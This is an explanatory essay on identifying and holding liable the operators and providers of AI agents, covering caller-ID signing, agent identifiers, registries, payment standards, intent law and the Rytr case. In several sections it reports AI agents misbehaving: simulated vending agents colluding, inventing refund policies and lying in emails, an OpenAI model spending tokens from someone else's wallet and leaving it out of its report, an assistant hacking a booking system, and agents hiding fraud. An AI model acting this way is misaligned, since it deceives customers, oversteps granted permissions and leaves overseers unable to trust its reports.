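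Many calls still have no signature. In the first half of 2025, large carriers signed 84% of the calls that passed between them, but only 21% of calls from smaller carriers had signatures, according to TNS (2025), a company that sells call analytics. Carriers can also give level A too readily. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, told the FCC that the ten carriers considered the largest sources of robocalls had given it to 89.4% of their calls. Carriers earn money from traffic, so they have a reason not to look closely at customers who bring a lot of it.

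Many of the carriers responsible are already known. ZipDX, a company that runs decoy phone numbers, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. The National Consumer Law Center complained that other carriers kept accepting calls from SK Teleco after repeated traces had shown them that it was involved in scams. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that carriers check the companies whose calls they accept, including the owners' identity documents, a real business address and any recent investigations. It also proposed a ban on accepting unsigned calls over internet-based networks.

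The FCC concentrated on carriers because there are far fewer of them than phone connections. The database listed 10,872 carriers in April 2026, while the United States has about 471 million connections. Similarly, a regulator can't vet every AI agent, but it could require a limited number of hosts, payment processors and marketplaces to know their customers and answer questions about them.

### Identifiers for agents

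Most online services give an agent's account a key or password, but each works only on that service, so it cannot link a pitch made on one service to the payment received on another. An agent identifier would work across services and point to a responsible person. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user and the companies that developed and deployed it.

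*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) works out the idea in more detail. It proposes an ID that combines a unique string for one running copy of an agent with information about that copy, such as past incidents or the copy that created it. The company that runs the agent for its user would issue the ID, and each service the agent contacts would receive it. The ID need not include the user's name, because the company can keep the name in its own records and release it under a warrant.

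Encrypted connections prevent anyone from altering an agent's ID on its way to the recipient, and digital signatures expose IDs forged in another company's name. To prevent someone from attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent, the issuer has to bind the ID securely to what the agent sends.

Chan and colleagues describe an agent that creates several others to make scam calls. The phone company stores each calling agent's ID with its call records. After victims complain, the police take those IDs to the companies hosting the agents, trace them all to the same parent agent, and obtain the user's name. They concede that investigators could probably identify the user by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs mainly save time in this example.

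The gain could be much larger with a fleet. Suppose one host runs all 5,000 agents of the hypothetical operator who sells fake expert reports, and links their IDs to the same parent. A single $20 test purchase would then lead to a list of the whole fleet.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours decentralised identifiers, which an operator can generate cryptographically and which are unique without a central issuer. They suit operators who run their own agents, and they let customers confirm that they are dealing with the same agent as before. However, a regulator has no issuer to ask for the operator's name, unless someone has separately verified the operator and linked them to the identifier.

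In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, proposed a project on applying existing login and permission standards to AI agents, focusing on companies that want to control the agents in their own systems. Once a regulator had traced an agent to a company, the resulting logs could be valuable evidence of which employee authorised the agent to do what, but a swindler has little reason to keep such logs.

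### Registration as a condition of doing business

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links an agent's action to a human. "Thick" identity identifies each agent as a distinct, lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can impose consequences on the agent itself. They consider thick identity necessary because people will often be unable to predict or supervise what their agents do.

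One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Whoever controls its private key could issue limited permissions to individual agents, such as approval to spend up to $100. A business would check an agent's permission against a public registry before dealing with it. Each action would leave a signed record, which investigators could use to trace the action from the agent's permission to the A-corp and then to its owner.

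If the invented operator put all 5,000 agents under one A-corp, a regulator would need only one look-up. The operator might prefer a separate A-corp for each agent, though Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage that. A search of the registry by owner would still find all 5,000. This use of the registry needs only thin identity. The case for thick identity is more speculative because it assumes that agents will obey the law to protect the A-corp's money.

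Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to work. Someone harmed by a stranger's agent had no chance to ask for its credentials, dishonest agents will give false ones, and some customers want secrecy or would rather not know. The law would therefore have to require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to check that they have. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm.

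*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also proposes making registration a condition of taking part in the economy, with an independent registry that ties each AI system to an identified legal person. The paper notes that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. Both registries remain proposals.

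### Payment standards

The payment industry has moved faster, because merchants and banks need to know whether a customer approved a purchase. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, the customer signs a "mandate", which can cover an exact basket of goods or, if the agent will buy later, set limits such as a maximum price. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published the following month, agents sign their requests to a shop's website so the shop can check that Visa recognises the agent. Mastercard replaces the card number with a token for use by a particular agent. In each case a bank has normally already verified the cardholder, so investigators can trace the purchase to a person in a few steps.

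x402 works differently. When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with a price and a destination. The agent signs a transfer of stablecoins, which are crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value, a third party confirms the transfer, and the server releases the item. The agent needs no account with the seller. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reports that Coinbase, which created x402, counted more than 160 million payments by agents on its network in June 2026, and that an industry foundation now governs the standard. The signature proves control of a wallet, and the wallet's owner may be unknown.

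These standards identify buyers, so they could help enforce purchase limits, for example by showing that 200 agents bought tickets for the same cardholder. They do much less against deceptive selling, because the invented operator's agents are the sellers and their victims are honest customers with valid cards. The useful identity check in that case is the one a payment processor makes when it opens the seller's account.

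| Credential | Who issues it | What it proves | Who checks it | Who could misuse the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIR/SHAKEN signature | The originating carrier, using a certificate from an approved authority | Which carrier signed the call, and what it claims to know about the caller | The recipient's carrier | Carriers, or anyone who obtains their call records |
| Agent ID (Chan and colleagues) | The company that runs the agent for its user | Which agent acted and, in some cases, which agent created it | Services the agent contacts | The issuer, or services that track the agent's activity |
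| Decentralised identifier | The operator | That the same key holder is acting | Anyone dealing with the agent | Anyone who can connect its uses across services |
| A-corp credential (Arbel and colleagues) | The A-corp, with keys listed in a public registry | That the agent may act for an entity with a known owner | Banks, platforms and other businesses | Governments, or competitors searching the registry |
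| Card payment credential | The customer, the card network or both, depending on the standard | That the customer approved the purchase, or that the network recognises the agent | Merchants, card networks and banks | Merchants and networks building profiles of customers |
| x402 payment signature | Nobody; the wallet's own key is enough | Control of a wallet | The seller and the company that confirms payment | Anyone who can link the public transfers to a person |

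### Objections

Identifiers could expose people who have done nothing wrong. A long-running agent's contacts and purchases reveal a lot about its user, and companies could track the agent's ID across services much as they track people with cookies. A government could also demand the names of the people behind agents that criticise it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that a trusted intermediary hold the names and release them only when needed. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, where the shop sees a valid card and the bank knows whose it is. But they also want A-corps to disclose their owners and to record changes of ownership publicly. Unless the law restricted access to those records, anyone could look up the person the credential was meant to shield.

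Traceback is a better model for privacy because each carrier keeps its own records and answers questions about particular calls, so there is no central archive of all calls to steal. This is slower, and it fails when a company does not answer. Still, a central file of everyone who runs an AI agent would probably meet as much resistance as the Consolidated Audit Trail did.

Small operators would find the costs harder to bear. TNS said in its 2026 report that smaller carriers face "a fundamentally different financial calculus" when deciding whether to invest in signing calls. Registration fees are also a poor deterrent, because a fee of $10 per agent each year would cost the invented operator $50,000, less than 3% of its annual profit of $1.8 million, but might exceed everything an honest hobbyist's agent earns. For operators who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest a model like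 Let's Encrypt, which automated creating security certificates for websites. They would also limit any ID requirement to settings such as large payments and contact with people. Arbel and colleagues consider a lighter version limited to high-risk fields.

Some operators will use stolen identities or pay people to lend theirs. A genuine credential may then lead to the wrong person, and an innocent user may struggle to prove that someone else's agent was responsible. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. If someone lent their identity, the police can at least question them, and they risk lasting damage to the reputation attached to the ID.

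Careless issuers may be a bigger problem than thieves. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because dubious sites needed a certificate more. Carriers that originate many robocalls fail in a similar way by using level A generously. Regulators would need the power to punish issuers and revoke their authority, as they can with carriers.

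The hardest agents to trace would have no ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that services let these agents in but limit what they can do. A payment company or marketplace could do this if it can detect agents. But an email inbox accepts messages from almost anyone, and its owner often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote them. If email providers blocked every sender without an ID, they would block people too. An ID requirement could make it harder for the invented operator to get paid, but it would do little to keep its pitches out of people's inboxes.

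### When few companies know the operator

Tracing depends on at least one company knowing who the operator is. It is harder when the agent runs on an open-weight model, because no model provider has a customer record for the operator. An operator can also use a self-held crypto wallet, whose owner keeps the keys, without a bank or exchange checking their identity. Transfers usually appear on a public ledger, but under addresses, not names. If a host rents out computing power without asking who the customer is, investigators may find the server but not the operator's name.

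Fraud against ordinary customers is easier to trace than this suggests. Most small businesses will pay for a $20 report by card, so the invented operator needs someone to process card payments. An investigator who buys a report can ask the payment processor which bank account received the money, and then ask the bank who owns it. If the 5,000 agents share that account, the processor's records can connect them without any agent identifier. Even if the account is in someone else's name, the money still has to reach the operator, and each transfer creates another record that investigators can request.

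Agents that trade only in crypto, or sell only to other agents, may never need a card processor or a bank. Investigators would then have to rely on informants, undercover purchases or somebody exchanging the crypto for ordinary money. The account used to pay for the agent's model may be another lead. The agent that emailed Bruce Schneier had a crypto wallet but claimed to run on Claude. If that was true, somebody was paying for the model, and Anthropic or a company reselling access to it should have had a customer account that investigators could trace.

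## Holding the operator liable when the software chose the act

After identifying who runs an agent, the regulator must still show that this person is legally responsible for what the agent did. This is usually easy in civil law. It is harder for offences that require intent, when the operator told the agent only to make money and the software chose an unlawful way to do it.

### Why the operator is the first defendant

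The operator picks the AI agent's goal, gives it accounts and permissions, and keeps what it earns. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, bases liability on much the same facts. An agent's acts bind the principal, the person they act for, if the acts fall within the agent's authority. The law firm Baker McKenzie distinguishes actual authority, which the principal grants, from apparent authority, which a third party reasonably infers from the principal's words or conduct. If an operator lets 5,000 agents quote prices from a business address, a customer can probably hold the operator to a quoted price even if the operator had privately told the agents to charge more.

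Some lawyers object that software cannot be an agent in this sense. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) argues that an agent must consent to the role, that a bot cannot consent, and that a bot is therefore a tool of whoever deploys it. The operator is liable on either theory, but may be worse off if the bot is a tool. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was acting on private business, and that defense isn't available for a tool.

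US contract law has covered automated dealing since 2000, when the E-SIGN Act defined an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it at the time. A contract does not lose its force merely because such a program made it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable to that person.

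The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which a United Nations commission adopted in 2024, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. However, if the operator could not reasonably have expected the action, a customer who knew or should have known this cannot rely on it. For example, an agent might offer a free car with a $20 report. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, and it covers contracts, not fraud or other offences.

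In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, and the tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages.

Regulators pursuing deceptive selling have a still simpler route, because the main consumer laws do not require intent. Under the FTC Act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decision. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a cable company that gave a single customer one wrong date could have committed a misleading practice, even if the error was unintentional. The invented operator's promise of a human expert is therefore unlawful whether the operator wrote it or an agent made it up. However, the buyers are small businesses. The FTC protects them much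 as it protects individuals, but a regulator in the EU or the UK would have to use separate and generally weaker rules on misleading advertising to businesses.

### AB 316 and the regulators' statements

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Baker McKenzie. Suppose a customer loses money by relying on a report that an agent falsely described as expert-reviewed. The operator cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent made up the review on its own. It can still argue that the customer would have lost the money anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the false claim, or that the customer was partly to blame.

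AB 316 removes the defence that the agent acted by itself, but defendants may regain some of it through the foreseeability defence, by arguing that nobody could have expected the agent to do what it did. The two arguments are different, but the same evidence supports both. AB 316 also creates no new offence, and its wording, which refers to harm to a plaintiff, fits private lawsuits better than a regulator's action.

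The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, made a similar argument at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. As Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He criticised language that makes agents sound like people, because companies can use it to deflect blame, and said it was too early for new laws. PYMNTS summarised his message in the title *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). The remarks indicate which cases the FTC may bring, but they do not bind a court. The tool comparison also fits an agent that did what it was told better than one that achieved a lawful goal by unlawful means.

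British regulators also rely on existing law. On October 30, 2026, the CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how current rules apply to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will work together as more people use these agents. In an earlier foresight paper about organisations, quoted by Claw Times, the regulators wrote that "the deploying organisation remains legally responsible for compliance", however autonomous the agent is.

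### Offences that require intent

The heavier sanctions usually require proof of what somebody knew or meant.

| Law | Conduct | State of mind to prove |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, order to stop | Misleading customers | None |
| FTC Act, civil penalties for breaking an FTC rule | For example, selling fake reviews | Knowledge, or circumstances in which a reasonable person would have known |
| EU and UK market abuse rules, civil fines | Orders that give misleading signals | None |
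| US Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing | Orders cancelled before execution | Intent to cancel when placing the order |
| US wire fraud | Obtaining money by false claims | Intent to defraud |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Access without authorisation | Intentional access |

In trading cases, prosecutors got early practice in proving intent when software had carried out every step. In November 2015, in *United States v. Coscia*, a jury convicted the commodities trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, the first such conviction under the ban Congress passed in 2010. Coscia had used two programs that layered large false orders opposite a small real one, then did the same in reverse. He made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks.

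The case rested mainly on how the programs were designed. They cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, or as soon as the small order traded or anyone accepted even part of a large order. A trader who wanted to buy would have welcomed a partial trade. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The trading records matched this account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded but only 0.08% of his large ones, so the small orders were about 445 times as likely to trade.

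Coscia replied that other traders also cancel most of their orders, and that his were real because anyone could have accepted them before he cancelled them. The appeals court rejected this in 2017, reasoning that ordinary traders cancel when something changes after they place an order, whereas Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid trading at all. He received three years in prison. The jury could infer Coscia's intent from what he had told a programmer to build, so nobody had to decide what the software intended.

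Prosecutors found similar evidence against Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose orders contributed to the 2010 flash crash. He had asked software developers for a function that would cancel his orders if the market came close to them. He pleaded guilty in 2016, forfeited $12.9 million and agreed to a civil penalty of $25.7 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement. JPMorgan paid $920 million the same year over spoofing by its metals and Treasury traders. Two of those traders were later tried. Former colleagues testified about how the desk worked, and the judge sentenced one trader to two years and the other to a year and a day.

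The case against Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, involved AI but raised no difficult question about intent, because he had planned every part of the fraud himself. Prosecutors charged him in 2024 with using bots to stream hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. In 2017 he had emailed himself a calculation that 52 cloud accounts with 20 bots each, every bot playing about 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 streams a day and earn roughly $3,300 at half a cent per stream. In another email he told associates that they needed many songs quickly to get around the streaming services' anti-fraud policies. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million.

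### An agent told only to make a profit

Now suppose the hypothetical operator's instructions never mentioned a human expert. They told each agent to sell research reports and make as much profit as possible, and the agents added the mention of one because it helped sales.

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business tasks. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes their study, in which 20 commercial models each ran a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agents started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate, plus a charge for the text they processed. Their instructions neither told them to break rules nor forbade it. In some runs, four agents shared a market and could email each other.

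Agents invented company policies to avoid paying refunds, and some stopped considering refund requests at all because processing text cost money. Several agreed on prices. Three formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one caught another undercutting. Soltes concluded that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents had acted deliberately to raise profits.

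Figures from the same simulated market make that conclusion look too broad. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents running on 13 models. A language model classified each email, a program checked the email's factual claims against the simulator's records, and a language model then looked for intent in the sender's recorded reasoning. False claims, manipulation, collusion or threats appeared in 12.6% of the emails. Of the 79 agents, 59 sent at least one such email, and all 20 simulated years contained some.

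About 65% of the offending emails contained a false statement of fact, and about 21% involved collusion. Reasoning records were available for 218 of the offending emails, but only 33 (15%) confirmed an improper purpose, mostly in cases of collusion. None of the 131 records for false statements did. But carelessness does not explain everything, because the agents could have checked all 137 of their false claims about payments in a ledger, and in 73% of those cases they had read it within the previous simulated day. Another 69 emails looked innocent, although the reasoning behind them showed knowing misrepresentation. Li and colleagues had only summaries of the models' reasoning, so they probably missed some intent.

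The method used to convict Coscia works badly for AI agents. A prosecutor who examines the design finds a one-line instruction to make a profit, and whoever wrote it can truthfully testify to having asked for nothing else. The statistics are also weaker evidence of intent. An order that trades 0.08% of the time suggests a program built to avoid trading, but a false or improper statement in one email out of eight could just mean the program is unreliable.

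Even a written plan in the agent's own reasoning would not establish intent in law. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that software has neither legal personality nor, legally, a guilty mind. American courts attribute an employee's intent to the company, but only if an employee had that intent. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over trades between programs, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known. It could do so because the program was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same result. The programmer had therefore in effect decided the outcome in advance, whereas the operator of a language model has decided much less of the outcome.

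### The test-network wallet

OpenAI has published a real example of this gap between the task and the act. In *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, Grigera Naón (2026) describes a June 26, 2026 incident in which an internal research model was asked to update a crypto trading app and get its code to run on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Running code there requires a fee in test tokens. The prompt included neither a wallet containing tokens nor permission to spend any.

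After failing to get free tokens, the model wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, the words that unlock an account, were public. It found one with enough tokens and spent them. In its logs, the model considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It did not mention the spending in its final report. OpenAI discovered it on September 25, 91 days later, while auditing old runs.

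The loss was trivial. If real money had been taken, prosecutors would have had a taking, a written rationale for it and an incomplete report, but no person who meant to take anything. The person who set the task wanted a working app. A regulator would likely get further by asking why nobody looked at the log for three months. OpenAI has since blocked internet access in similar tests and expanded its monitoring.

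### Where hacking law falls short

US hacking law has the same weakness. Shortly after Ferguson's remarks, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. Ohm agrees that an agent's acts are not independent of the people who made it. But Zweifel-Keegan explains that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. The person behind an agent may not have intended any such access.

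Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports a case that fits Ohm's argument. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a place in a full fitness class, and the assistant hacked the booking system. If he knew it would do this, he would be like someone who hires a burglar, but if he did not, it is hard to say that he intentionally gained unauthorized access to the system.

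The gap is narrower when somebody designed the software to gain the access. Amazon sued Perplexity, the developer of an AI browser that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts, for entering protected parts of its site and disguising the automated activity as human browsing. A federal court found Amazon likely to win under the same Act and rejected, at that stage, the idea that an agent automatically inherits its user's right to be on a site. The court's order is on hold during an appeal. A presidential order of June 2026 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal or unlawful purpose, so it too is aimed at operators who have such a purpose.

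### Recklessness, negligence and a duty to supervise

Lawmakers could require less than intent. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* urges legislatures and enforcement agencies to prepare before prosecutors face the hard cases. ("Scienter" is the legal term for a culpable state of mind.)

Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it without good reason. It is already enough for some US market manipulation cases, though not for spoofing. Evidence that profit-seeking agents misbehave is growing, so an operator's claim not to have known the risk becomes less believable each year. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that a newer model had earned a record profit on the vending test while fabricating supplier bids and ignoring refunds. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026)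 found that simulated businesses run by agents often went bankrupt, and that pressure to recover losses could push the agents towards harmful options such as dealing on the dark web. Li and colleagues found no link between falling revenue and improper emails, but they had usable revenue data for only 196 emails, too few to rule one out.

A vague instruction can also let an operator benefit from dishonesty without asking for it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. People cheated more when they could hand the task to an AI system, especially if they only had to set a general goal. Some of them presumably wanted the dishonest result but preferred not to ask for it. US criminal law can treat such an operator as having known about the dishonesty, but only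 if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. An operator who tells an agent to "maximise profit" and doesn't check its emails may not meet that test.

A precaution can be as simple as an added instruction, which helps a regulator argue that leaving it out was unreasonable. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), pricing agents told to maximise profit charged $1.554 on average and earned more than they would have under competition. When they were also told to avoid collusion, they charged $1.474 and the extra profit disappeared. But *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants and found that stating the penalty for a violation could turn a legal duty into a calculation that favoured breaking it. An operator who adds a list of fines to the instructions without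 testing the effect has shown little care.

Negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care, even if the operator was unaware of the risk. Foreseeability can be hard to prove, because courts often ask whether the defendant could have predicted this sort of harm, and agents are useful partly because they find methods nobody predicted. LawAI, a legal research institute, has proposed that courts use clear categories that favour plaintiffs to decide whether an operator owes a duty of care. Courts would still examine the facts closely to decide whether the operator broke that duty and whether the breach caused the harm. The proposal concerns personal injury and would do little for a business that lost $20, because American negligence law usually does not compensate purely financial losses caused by a stranger.

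Krook goes further and proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for users whose agents commit crimes that are a commonly known risk. The proposal also includes intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. It would close most of the gap in liability, but it could also criminalise a hobbyist who took sensible precautions, and people will disagree about when a risk has become common knowledge.

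A duty to supervise makes liability depend on the operator's own conduct. Soltes suggests holding the managers who oversee an agent responsible for what it does, but notes that much of the promised efficiency disappears if a person must approve every decision. Kolt (2026) doubts that conventional monitoring can cope with agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

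An operator can supervise its agents by reading a random sample of their emails. If each of the invented operator's 5,000 agents sent 50 emails a day, reading all 250,000 at ten seconds each would take nearly 700 hours. If 12.6% of them contained something improper, as in the vending simulation, a random sample of 50 would miss all of those only about once in 800 tries. A person reading that sample would notice the imaginary expert in minutes. Sampling is much less useful when a false statement looks plausible and has to be checked against other records, or when an agent can do its damage within seconds, as in trading.

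The law already contains duties of this kind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and didn't. Since September 2025, large organisations in the UK have committed an offence if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud for their benefit, unless they had reasonable procedures to prevent it. An AI agent's lie would probably not trigger this offence, because a person must have committed the fraud. The invented operator's business is also too small to be covered. Extending the offence to automated systems and smaller firms would still be a smaller change than treating software as having a guilty mind.

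### The records that decide the case

Under any of these standards, the regulator needs evidence of what the operator asked for, allowed and knew. The operator's instructions to the agents matter most. If the operator told them to promise expert review, the case resembles Michael Smith's. If the instructions mention only profit, the regulator may learn more from earlier versions. For example, an operator who told the agents not to invent credentials, saw sales fall and then deleted that instruction has left good evidence of intent.

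An agent's permissions show how much its operator delegated to it. According to Baker McKenzie, the facts a court would examine include the credentials, instructions and system access that a company gave its agent. An operator who capped agents' spending at $5 but let them send emails without approval had evidently thought about the risk of overspending, and a lawyer would then ask about the risk from the emails.

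Ferguson told the Reuters event that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies now need permanent logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. That is sensible advice for an honest company, but Ferguson's remarks do not create a legal duty to keep logs. The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, which do not include those used for ordinary selling. Deleting logs after an investigation begins can still be a crime. In the United States, knowingly destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors may find that intent easier to prove than the original fraud.

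Investigators should not rely on an agent's account of its work. In the experiments in *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026), agents serving a company's profits suppressed evidence of fraud and violence in most cases to protect the company. The OpenAI model's final report was incomplete too, but the log of its actions was complete. Records that the surrounding software writes automatically, and that the agent cannot edit, are therefore better evidence than the agent's summaries. Investigators can compare these records with the emails customers received and the payments a processor recorded.

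Unlike the other records, warnings can show when the operator learned of a false promise. Suppose the instructions mention only profit, and a customer writes on March 1 to ask for the expert's name. Until then, the operator can plausibly claim not to have known about the promise. If the operator reads the message, refunds the $20 and leaves all 5,000 agents running, the operator knows the promise is false for every report they sell with it in April.

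## When the provider of the AI is liable

A judgment against the operator may achieve little if the operator lives abroad, has spent the money or restarts the agents under another name. The company that supplied the AI is usually easier to find and better able to pay, and it may be able to stop many operators at once. But the supplier never promised anyone a human expert, and nearly all of its customers may be honest. In the United States, the argument over when a supplier is liable has centred on Rytr, a small writing tool.

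### The Rytr case

Rytr sold a package of more than 40 AI writing tools for texts such as emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. One tool wrote customer reviews from a product's name or some keywords, and subscribers paying $29 a month could generate as many reviews as they liked.

On September 25, 2024, the FTC published a complaint charging Rytr with deception and unfairness. The deception charge relied on a doctrine called means and instrumentalities, which makes a supplier liable for giving others the means to deceive consumers. Rytr's tool added specific details that the user had never entered, so anyone who posted its reviews unedited would almost certainly be posting something false. The FTC called the service unfair because it could produce any number of reviews regardless of accuracy and, in the FTC's view, had little or no legitimate use. According to Rytr's records, some customers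 had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and the consent order banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

Two of the five commissioners dissented. Andrew Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, pointed out that the FTC had not identified a single published Rytr review, let alone a false one. He argued that an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft and correct it, and that if a company broke the law whenever somebody might use its product to deceive, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking it too. He also thought that punishing a company for helping people write endangered free speech. Melissa Holyoak, the other dissenter, criticized the unfairness charge. The majority approved the final order on December 16, 2024.

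A year later Ferguson was chairman, and the White House had told the FTC to look for past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025, with Rytr's consent, the FTC cancelled the settlement. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explained that the complaint had not described a violation of the law and that the ban therefore protected nobody.

No court has ruled on Rytr, so neither the complaint nor the cancellation is a binding precedent, and a future Commission could return to the older view. But an AI company that the FTC sues will quote the 2025 order. A regulator therefore needs a case that would succeed even under the FTC's current, narrower reading of the law.

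### Three situations in which a supplier is liable

The FTC kept the doctrine when it dropped the Rytr order. It listed three situations in which courts and the Commission have recognised the doctrine, and left open whether there are others.

One way a provider can be liable is by supplying deceptive material. In an old case against the Regina company, a supplier gave retailers a misleading list price, which they repeated to shoppers. Organisers of pyramid schemes do something similar when they give recruits false sales material. An agent developer would also be supplying deceptive material if it wrote a script that falsely promised expert review and shipped it with its agents.

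The provider's liability is less clear when the model makes up the false claim. The FTC reasoned that Rytr had not created deceptive marketing material itself, and that its customers might merely have used its tool to do so. That reasoning makes sense if a customer asks for a fake review, but less so if the operator asks only for profit and the agent invents an expert, since the operator did not write the claim either. A regulator could argue that the false material then originated with the provider's system, but no court has decided the point.

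A provider can also be liable for supplying a product that is deceptive in itself. This doctrine grew out of *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a clothing maker sold retailers garments falsely labelled as wool. The Supreme Court held the maker responsible for deceiving shoppers, even though the retailers knew the labels were false. Courts later applied the doctrine to punch boards made for illegal lotteries. A product advertised as "500 agents that pose as your satisfied customers" might qualify. A general-purpose model would not, because in the FTC's view a product with a legitimate use that benefits consumers cannot be inherently deceptive.

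The remaining issue is knowledge. A supplier of an otherwise lawful product is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive. In *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its famous name to another firm, which sold clocks and misled buyers into thinking that the clockmaker had made them. The licence itself was lawful, but the clockmaker was liable because it knew what the other firm was doing and did not stop it.

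"Reason to know" covers a supplier that had enough facts to draw the obvious conclusion but did not. Ferguson accepts this standard in his dissent, though at one point he writes that the government must show the defendant "knew". The 2025 order is clearer and covers both actual knowledge and constructive knowledge (what a company should have realised). The FTC concluded that the Rytr complaint met neither standard. The complaint showed that some customers generated suspiciously many reviews, but not that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone published them or used them to deceive.

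### What changes after a proven case

A proven case can supply the link that was missing in Rytr. Suppose a regulator wins a contested case against the hypothetical operator of 5,000 agents, and the court finds that the promised expert never existed. The regulator sends the judgment to the model provider and the agent developer, along with the operator's account details, its instructions to the agents and some of the emails. Before this, each company may have known the operator only as a busy customer. Now each knows that the operator sent the text, that the text was false and that buyers paid because of it. If either company is still serving the operator a month later, the regulator can use the dated letter it sent with the judgment to show what that company knew.

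Ferguson's comparison with pencils works poorly at this stage because a pencil maker has no contact with a pencil after selling it, whereas a model provider supplies its service again with every request and can refuse the next one. The clockmaker in *Waltham Watch* was in the same position as the provider, because its licence continued while the fraud went on. An open-weight model is more like a pencil because its developer supplies it once, when someone downloads it. A letter that arrives a year later does not change what the developer knew at the time of the download.

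It is harder to say whether a proven case against one operator gives a provider reason to know about others. Suppose the provider searches its customers' instructions and finds 40 other operators whose agents promise expert review. Some presumably do employ experts, so the provider asks each operator for the expert's name. Of the 40, 25 give a name that checks out and 15 don't answer. If the provider keeps serving those 15 without asking anything more, a regulator has a good argument that it had reason to know. Without the earlier case, the provider probably wouldn't have known which promise to look for.

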